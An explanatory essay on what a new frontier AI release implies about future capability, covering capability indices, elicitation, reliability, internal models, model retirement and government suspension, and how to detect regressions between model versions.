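# Whether a new frontier AI model sets a lower bound on future capability, and how to tell a research dead end from a plateau

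## Releases, training inputs and measures of progress

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that matches or beats the best performance any released model had reached before it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make most of the advances in that performance, and in 2026 some of them released new models every month or two. People conclude from each release that later AI will be able to do at least as much. They also treat a large improvement as evidence that the current way of building AI still works, and a small one as evidence that it will yield little further improvement.

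Investors, regulators and safety researchers rely on conclusions about AI progress. Judging those conclusions requires knowing what a company releases, what goes into training it, and what the usual scores measure.

### What a laboratory releases

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download ("open-weight" models), and others keep the weights private and sell access.

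A single release often includes several models. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored them at about 161, 159 and 156 on its capability index (explained below). Anyone who compares GPT-5.6 with an older model has to say which version they mean.

Laboratories also run models that the public cannot use, or cannot use yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work inside the laboratory, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. Such a model may already be on sale, and if not, it often goes on sale later. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development, and the company published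 detailed test results for it before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis since updated, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that their makers appear to have used internally before release. It adds that a company may keep a model internal permanently.

That last possibility may become more common. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked researchers what laboratories would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant described a laboratory that trains a big model, never releases it, and sells cheaper models distilled from it. (Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".)

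So the public record of AI capability lags behind the private one by an unknown amount. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a run of disappointing releases means that research has stalled or that a company has chosen to sell something smaller than its best model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, got unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Companies can also use their strongest internal systems to speed up the research behind their next public ones, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out.

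### The inputs to progress

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage has its own inputs.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make it better at predicting them. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but hasn't been specifically trained to be useful. The inputs are data and computing power, or "compute". As of late 2025, the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold.

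Post-training then shapes the base model, partly through more imitation on narrower and better-chosen examples. The part that matters most for recent progress is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's answer with the correct one, and the update makes successful lines of reasoning more likely. Automatic checks take little effort to run and leave little room for dispute, but many tasks don't have one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where RL is harder to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

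Inference compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and within limits, more steps produce better answers on hard problems. A model can therefore get quite different scores with the same weights, depending on how long the tester lets it run. Scores also depend on the model's tools and on the software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for bringing out what a model can do.

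Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, or do things that were previously impossible with any amount of compute. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Its example is GPT-5, which beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Chips used for one purpose are unavailable for the others, so a company with a popular product might train its next model more slowly even if further training would still improve its models.

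The mix of inputs also changes over time. Until about 2024, most improvement came from making pre-training bigger; since then, a growing share has come from post-training and inference. A release combines all the inputs, and readers can't tell from its headline score how much each contributed. If pre-training stopped producing gains, scores could keep rising for some time from RL alone. The claim that "AI has hit a wall" is therefore hard to assess unless the person making it says which input they mean.

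### Prediction error and ability

During pre-training, developers track a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its data. Text reaches the model as *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next:

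$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If it raised that probability to one half, the loss would fall to about 0.69.

Loss is an attractive measure because developers can forecast it. Scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict loss from a model's size, data and compute, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But people want models that can do tasks such as fixing bugs or proving theorems, and the relationship between loss and ability is much less regular. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as the *International AI Safety Report* notes, its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws. Conversely, prompting models to work step by step abruptly made them much better at adding large numbers, without changing their loss.

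Some of the irregularity is plain arithmetic. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model must get every one right, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the last. That is perfectly steady progress. Here is what a test of the whole task would record:

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 40% | under 1% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 78% |
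| 1.25% | 88% |

An observer who saw only the right-hand column would report a breakthrough in the middle and a slowdown at the end, though neither happened to the underlying error rate. Real tasks are messier (models can notice a mistake and go back), but a smooth change in one quantity can still look like a jump or a stall in another.

### Two yardsticks

A single test stops distinguishing between the leading models once they answer nearly everything correctly, a state known as benchmark saturation. Two measures are meant to get around this problem.

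The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) pools many tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41, combined into one scale by way of the models that have taken several of the same tests. The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each test $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and sets the expected score at

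$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Each test's slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 index points on the ARC-AGI test and about 35 on WeirdML. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

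METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself is usually several times faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour office job, because the people METR timed had no background knowledge of the project. METR's newest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model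 capabilities are improving rapidly*, which adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones.

### Slowdown, plateau, ceiling, dead end

People use these four words almost interchangeably when a release disappoints. They make different claims:

- A *slowdown* is a period in which gains continue but get smaller.
- A *plateau* is a period without measurable gains, whatever its cause and however long it lasts.
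- A *ceiling* is the level that a given method approaches and cannot pass, however much anyone spends on it.
- A *dead end* is a research direction whose ceiling lies below its goal and which no affordable extension would raise far enough.

A record of past results can show a slowdown or a plateau, but it cannot by itself establish a ceiling or a dead end, because those are claims about what would happen if people kept trying.

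Five successive models built by the same method might score 40, 55, 61, 62 and 62 out of 100 on a test, with gains of 15, 6, 1 and 0. This could be only a slowdown, because rounding might hide a small rise, say from 61.6 to 62.4. It is a plateau if the test cannot detect differences that small. The scores also fit a ceiling of 62.5 fairly well. A curve that starts at 40 and closes two thirds of the remaining distance to that ceiling with each model gives 40, 55, 60, 61.7 and 62.2, all within a point of the actual scores. Whether such a ceiling makes the method a dead end depends on the developers' goal and the cost of extending the method, neither of which can be read from the scores. It would be a dead end if they were aiming for 90 and had no affordable way to extend the method, but it would be no obstacle if they were aiming for 60.

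The fitted curve is only weak evidence of a plateau. METR declines to fit an S-shaped curve to its time horizons partly because, when the data cover only the early stretch, small differences in them can greatly change where the curve levels off. Five points that already show a slowdown seem more informative, but they would look the same if the developers had cut their spending after the third model, or if the test's answer key were wrong on a third of the questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario in which progress stalls before 2030, with possible causes including diminishing returns, a shortage of compute and a drop in investment, of which only diminishing returns would be a limit of the method itself.

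Calling a trend a slowdown assumes that equal steps on the scale mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has this property. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

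Frontier scores have already plateaued once. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. The uncertainty on each score is several points, so there was no measurable gain for nearly a year. By December 2024, o1, an early reasoning model, held the record at 142.7. Models built with the older method, without long reasoning, also kept improving, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so that method had not hit its ceiling during the flat year.

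The two remaining questions are what a model's release guarantees about later models, and what would show that a method is finished when scores stay flat.

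## Working out what a release puts a lower bound on

In *Co-Intelligence*, the business professor Ethan Mollick advises readers to assume that today's AI is the worst they will ever use. In *Worst AI Principle*, parmsam lists this as one of the book's four principles and concludes that people should plan their work as if the next version will fix today's weaknesses, because today's failures are "the floor, not the ceiling".

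That is sensible planning advice. As a statement about what a release guarantees, though, it runs together five claims. Each sets a *capability floor*, a level of ability below which later AI supposedly won't fall:

- *Existence*: developers can build this ability with known methods at a known cost.
- *Measurement*: the best score anyone has got out of a model is a lower bound on what that model can do.
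- *Secrecy*: the public model is a lower bound on what the laboratory has.
- *Availability*: users will keep access to the ability.
- *Succession*: the next model will be at least as good.

The claims have different premises and fail in different circumstances. When a company switches off an old model, for example, its users lose access, but the company still has a copy and still knows how to build another.

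### Why the frontier cannot fall

People often defend the slogan by pointing out that AI records only ever go up. That is true of any record. If release $i$ came out at time $t_i$ and scored $s_i$, the frontier at time $t$ is the highest score up to then:

$$M(t) = \max_{i:\,t_i \le t} s_i$$

When another model comes out, the list of scores gains one entry and loses none, so

$$M(t_{n+1}) = \max\big(M(t_n),\, s_{n+1}\big) \ge M(t_n)$$

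whatever the new score $s_{n+1}$ happens to be. The highest roll of a die so far never falls either, and the die isn't improving.

Suppose a company releases five models:

| Release | Score | Change from predecessor | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | – | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | +8 | 58 |
| 3 | 55 | −3 | 58 |
| 4 | 63 | +8 | 63 |
| 5 | 60 | −3 | 63 |

The frontier rises by 13 points over the five releases and never drops, but a customer who always moves to the newest version gets a worse model twice. Under the formula, the sixth release could score 40, which would leave the frontier at 63, or 80, which would raise it to 80.

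Random error also pushes the measured frontier up. If five models have the same ability, and a test adds normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 points to each score, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 2.3 points above their true score. With ten such models, the excess is about 3.1 points. Part of a slow rise in the record score can therefore come from luck as more models are tested.

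### Existence

A released model is very good evidence that its abilities are possible. This mainly assumes that the model worked out the answers and that they weren't in its training data. If so, the developer can reproduce the ability by copying the weights, without repeating the training.

The "known methods" may be known only to the developer, though in practice competitors have caught up quickly. Epoch AI puts the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, at 149.7 on its capability index, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier. It estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh of GPT-5's training compute, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Some of a reduction like that can come from distilling stronger models, which is possible only if those models already exist.

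Falling costs strengthen this lower bound. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate it falls to an eighth in two years, and many companies can afford to build an ability that only one could afford before. But the cost of training the *best* model has risen about fivefold a year, so the falling cost of existing abilities is no evidence that anyone will pay to develop new ones.

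### Measurement and elicitation

Write $s(m,e)$ for the score of model $m$ under set-up $e$, a particular combination of prompts, tools, time limit and number of attempts. What the model can do is the maximum over all possible set-ups, and testers have only tried some of them:

$$\max_{e \,\in\, \text{tried}} s(m,e) \;\le\; \max_{e \,\in\, \text{possible}} s(m,e)$$

The mathematics is the same as for the frontier, with set-ups in place of releases, but it supports a stronger conclusion here because the weights stay the same between tests. A success under one set-up therefore shows what the same model can do, even if it failed under another.

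Models can score much higher under far more generous conditions than published tests usually allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic use millions of tokens, summarise their earlier work when it grew too long, and submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, rose by a similar amount when the limit went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. Scores on HealthBench, a medical test, barely moved. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested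 were still improving when their tokens ran out, so even the largest budget didn't show how well they could do.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect of the software around the model, known as a *scaffold*, by running five models on 139 general-assistant questions under three different ones. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 points once Starace removed runs that a software fault had spoiled, and by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, and the results contradicted this. (The simplest scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the way it organised the work may not explain the whole 28 points.)

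*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration. It also cites a METR finding that, on some tasks, differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task, though a fair success is strong evidence that it can.

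"Fair" covers several premises:

- The grading has to be right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that two programs for extracting a model's final answer can give different scores to identical text. A program that misses correct answers leaves the lower bound intact, but one that accepts wrong answers breaks it.
- The success mustn't be luck. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. If a model had a 10% chance of stumbling on the answer in each run, it would succeed at least once 41% of the time, but at least twice only 8% of the time.
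- The help the model received has to be part of the claim. In half the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points with that information and 9 without it. The higher figure is a lower bound for a model *plus someone who already knows the answer*.

McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit for any correct submission, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, so a model that can produce the right answer doesn't always give it as its first or last one.

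### Why a high score does not bound reliability

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test around this difference. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question several times.

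On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When one success in four tries was enough, they scored 100%. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and across the variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 points.

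A good single-try score is a weak guarantee of repeated success. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time, sixteen in a row 61% of the time, and a hundred in a row 5% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, so long runs of success are more common than these figures suggest, but the model also fails some questions repeatedly.

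The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong. The results still show that a model able to answer a question doesn't necessarily answer it reliably, since the same models had demonstrated they could answer these questions.

More thinking time doesn't fix everything either. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger weakness using 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, solved 9 puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three human participants averaged 96%. Fable 5 scores higher than GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, so the general score didn't predict which of the two would do better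 on these puzzles. The six models also tended to solve different puzzles, so a list of everything that at least one model can do may describe a combination of abilities that no single model has.

To put a lower bound on reliability, a tester has to measure it directly. If a model succeeds in all $n$ independent trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least about $1 - 3/n$. A hundred successes with no failures support a claim of at least 97%, and a claim of at least 99.9% requires about 3,000. The bound applies only to work that resembles the trials.

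### Public models and internal models

A laboratory has access to its own public models, so its best model must be at least as good as the best one it has released. This lower bound is close to a logical truth, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the best internal model can be.

Sometimes there is a visible gap between what a model can do and what the public can get it to do. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker. A member of the public who tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks would therefore measure the safeguards as much as the model.

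Delaying a release can also create a gap between the public model and the internal one. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. OpenAI's models gained about 5 points on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At that pace, a six-month delay would put the public model 6 or 7 points behind the internal one. This is only an illustration, since the current delay is unknown and probably varies by model.

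The researchers interviewed for that study also said that pressure to sell, leaks, and a culture of boasting about results keep the gap small. But companies may worry that competitors will distil any model they release.

Charnock and colleagues warn that the best unreleased models are especially hard to assess. Epoch AI's table lists one, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, without a score. The laboratories themselves may not know exactly how capable these models are. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that companies publish test results around a public release, but it is unclear whether they test systems for internal use as thoroughly. The law doesn't reliably fill this gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that rules often don't clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, which lets some internal systems avoid scrutiny.

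### Keeping access

The best ability that users can get at a given time is

$$A(t) = \max\{\,s_i : \text{users can get model } i \text{ at time } t\,\}$$

Unlike the frontier, this number can fall, because models can drop off the list.

Developers routinely retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists more than a dozen retired models, and requests to them fail. The company retires models to free computing capacity for new ones and gives at least 60 days' notice. Claude Opus 4.1 was available from August 5, 2025 to August 5, 2026. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and is due to retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.

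Most users get a better model when an old one is retired. Anthropic recommended that Opus 4.1 customers move to Opus 4.8, which scores 14 points higher on Epoch AI's index. But some people need a particular model, such as a researcher halfway through a comparison or a company that has tested one version thoroughly. Anthropic acknowledges these drawbacks. It also promises to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models public again one day. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping models public, so a retired model's abilities still exist and Anthropic could in principle restore access.

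Governments can remove a model much faster. On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

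According to Anthropic, the order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. That comparison comes from the company subject to the order, and the government gave no details of its concern in its letter. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 went back to a set of US organisations after separate approval on June 26. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

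For nearly three weeks, the best Anthropic model open to the public was Opus 4.8, which scored 158.3 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 161.0 for Fable 5. The frontier didn't change, because Fable 5 had already achieved its score. Nor did the best score available from any company, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.3, was still on sale. Competition between companies protects users from losing general ability unless an order covers several companies, but it can't protect someone who depends on one model.

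When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Many subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they needed usage credits. A particular user can pay more for an ability even as the cost of building it falls.

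Even a product's name doesn't guarantee a level of ability. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI used the name for more than one model and chose which one answered. Mollick complained, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best available AI and sometimes one of the worst.

Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because once enough people have copies, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, although a government can still make using them illegal. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, has open weights and scores 152.7, about a point below what GPT-5.2 had reached six months earlier. That level is now about as secure as a lower bound on capability can be. Running the model still takes a lot of memory. In *Bigger models are not the way*, the blogger arrowtsx (2026) gives its size as 753 billion parameters,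 which would fill 753 gigabytes at one byte each. Smaller open models run on ordinary computers, and Raffel cites reports that some of them are useful for programming.

### The next model

Most people who repeat the slogan mean the succession claim, which has the weakest support. It is true only if a developer keeps spending, the spending keeps producing gains, and the developer wants a more capable model rather than a cheaper or faster one.

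In a rough count based on Epoch AI's scores, new models scored higher than their predecessors in 17 of 19 cases across five product lines: OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus from 4 to 4.8, Google's Gemini Pro from 2.5 to 3.1, Moonshot's Kimi from K2 Thinking to K2.7 Code, and Z.ai's GLM from 4.6 to 5.2. The exceptions were GPT-5.1, at 149.8 after GPT-5's 150.0, and Kimi K2.7 Code, at 150.1 after K2.6's 151.4. Both drops, and several of the rises, are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Showing that a version has lost an ability therefore takes a more direct test.

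Companies also choose what to release. If a training run produces a worse model, the company can keep it internal, train it further, or sell it as a small, cheap version. The 17 out of 19 figure therefore covers only released models, and the success rate of training runs may well be lower.

Raffel explains how such a run could end by comparing it to aviation. When Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, airliners had been getting faster and larger for years, and the company's main hope was a supersonic airliner. Sixty years later, most airliners still resemble the 747, because halving the time of an Atlantic crossing wasn't worth the cost and noise. Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, is an even better example, because it proved that supersonic passenger service was possible. It carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and then the airlines withdrew it without a successor.

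Raffel suspects that language models could become good enough in the same way, so that most users won't pay for more. The analogy is imperfect because supersonic flight stayed expensive, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI performance keeps falling. A level that is too expensive this year may be affordable in two years. Anthropic has also added Fable 5.1 and 5.2 to its list of active models since Raffel wrote in July 2026. But Raffel does identify the right premise, that progress can stop because the next step isn't worth its price, even when engineers know how to take it.

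### What a small release adds

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.3 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, against 155.6 for Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The uncertainty range on each score is about ten points wide. A release like this changes the five floors by different amounts:

| Floor | How secure it is | What a small release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Near certain if the result is genuine | A slightly higher level, if the gain is real |
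| Secrecy | Near certain, but the size of the gap is unknown | Almost nothing, since the laboratory may be holding back something stronger |
| Measurement | Conditional on fair grading, unseen questions and a stated set-up | A lower bound for the new model only |
| Availability | Conditional on the company, the law and the price; near certain only for copied weights | Sometimes a loss, if the company retires an older model to make room |
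| Succession | A habit of the industry | One more instance of the habit |

A small gain on a short test can understate the difference between two versions of a model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models make better use of very large token budgets, so the gap may be wider on a long test. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later models' scores generally kept rising.

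A release can also matter without raising the frontier. GPT-5.4 Mini, a small model from March 2026, scored 149.0, within about a point of what OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 had scored seven months earlier. This showed that OpenAI could get nearly the same general ability from a much smaller model.

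## Testing whether a newer model has lost abilities

GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5 have nearly the same average score, but they needn't succeed on the same questions. Even a clear rise in the average doesn't rule out a *regression*, the loss of some ability from one model version to the next. A composite index is a weighted sum of test scores. If test $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the score on it changes by $\Delta s_k$, the index changes by

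$$\Delta S = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta s_k$$

and this sum can be positive even when several of its terms are negative.

### More right answers and more wrong guesses

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in October 2026, scored 59 on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. This was nine points more than Gemini 4 Argon, released a month earlier. One of the index's nine tests, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions and lets models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon answered 58% correctly and Argon 48%, but that Carbon's "hallucination rate" was 11%, compared with 4% for Argon. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess.

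The published percentages imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

| | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48 | 58 |
| Wrong | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Partly correct or declined | 49.9 | 37.4 |

Carbon gave ten more right answers than Argon and about 2.5 more wrong ones. Argon would be the better choice for anyone harmed more by one wrong answer than helped by four right ones.

The extra guessing hardly affects the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding wrong guesses at 5%, so Carbon gained 1 point for accuracy and lost 0.35 for guessing. Even if Carbon had guessed wrongly on every question it couldn't answer, it would still have beaten Argon by roughly four points overall.

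The comparison looks fair. Both models ran at the "high" reasoning setting, and at the same token prices they cost almost the same per index task ($7.76 and $7.68), which suggests that they did similar amounts of work. The version of the test matters too. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a 15% hallucination rate for Argon. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, and Argon's rate on the revised test was 4%. Anyone who compared Argon's 15% in September with the newer model's 11% in October would have reported an improvement.

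OpenAI's latest models show similar trade-offs. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on the index, but its hallucination rate was 59%, up from 50%, with both models at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also reports that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained two points on the main index but fell three points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on a separate index of coding agents. A 14-point drop on one test, SWE-Atlas-QnA, caused the fall, because the newer model left key facts out of its answers more often.

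### Why a successor can be worse

Training can improve one skill at the expense of another. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones give laboratories a reason to train models that always guess. If training caused a loss in this way, the loss should come with a gain in whatever training rewarded. Training a model to guess less can also reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. Argon scored 23 index points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its factual accuracy was 5 points lower. It may have known fewer facts or only declined to answer more often. Testers could find out by telling both models to give their best guess every time. If the accuracy gap closed, Argon had lost only the willingness to answer.

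*Forgetting* is a more literal loss. Fine-tuning a network on one kind of example can make it worse at tasks those examples don't cover, because it changes weights that the network also uses for those tasks. A developer can detect this by saving copies of the model before and after each stage of training and testing both on the older skill. Outsiders can run the same test only if the developer publishes both copies. Otherwise, their best evidence is a loss that persists across different prompts, tools and token limits.

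A company may also want a model that is cheaper to run. In *GPT-5*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company could have made "another giant model" but was short of chips, so it optimised GPT-5 partly for running cost. Even the same weights can give worse answers if a provider stores them at lower precision or caps the length of the output. For its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared 103 commercial services that run open-weight models with copies it ran itself, and 24 of the services scored measurably lower. Such a comparison can separate a fault in the service from a fault in the model, but it requires downloadable weights. With a closed model, a drop in quality that coincides with a change in price or speed only suggests the cause.

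Added refusals are easier to identify. A tester can read the failed answers, count refusals separately from mistakes, and ask equally difficult questions on harmless subjects. If the model answers those well, it still has the ability. But some safeguards don't produce a visible refusal. Fable 5, for example, sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a careless tester could attribute the older model's answers to Fable 5.

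A newer model can also seem to have lost an ability when no safeguard is involved, as happened with GPT-5, a name shared by several models. The software that chose between them, called a *router*, was broken at launch. thezvi argues that people underestimated the release partly because they judged the default GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Thinking. To check for routing, a tester can request each variant by name. If the stronger variant still succeeds where the default fails, the ability is intact and the router caused the failure. When a service doesn't let users choose a variant, one sign of routing is that the same question sometimes gets a quick, short answer and sometimes a slow, long one.

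### The GPT-4 drift study

In July 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study from Stanford and Berkeley, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, seemed to confirm it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks. GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at deciding whether a number was prime.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that the test was flawed because all 500 numbers were prime, as TechTalks reported in *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023). The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so a change in the default guess looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

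Guessing doesn't explain everything, though, because the March version of GPT-4 got most primes and most composites right when Chen, Zaharia and Zou examined results on both. Much of what changed was how each model responded to an instruction to reason step by step. The March version followed it when asked whether 17,077 was prime. It checked whether the number was even, found its square root, listed the smaller primes and tried dividing by each. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and lowered the June version's by 0.1. For GPT-3.5, it lowered the March version's accuracy by 0.9 points and raised the June version's by 15.8.

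A simpler explanation for the coding result is that the June models often wrapped their code in formatting marks meant for a chat window, which stopped it from running. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes that the researchers checked whether the models' code ran, but not whether it did what they had asked for. Removing the marks before the test would have shown whether the code itself had got worse.

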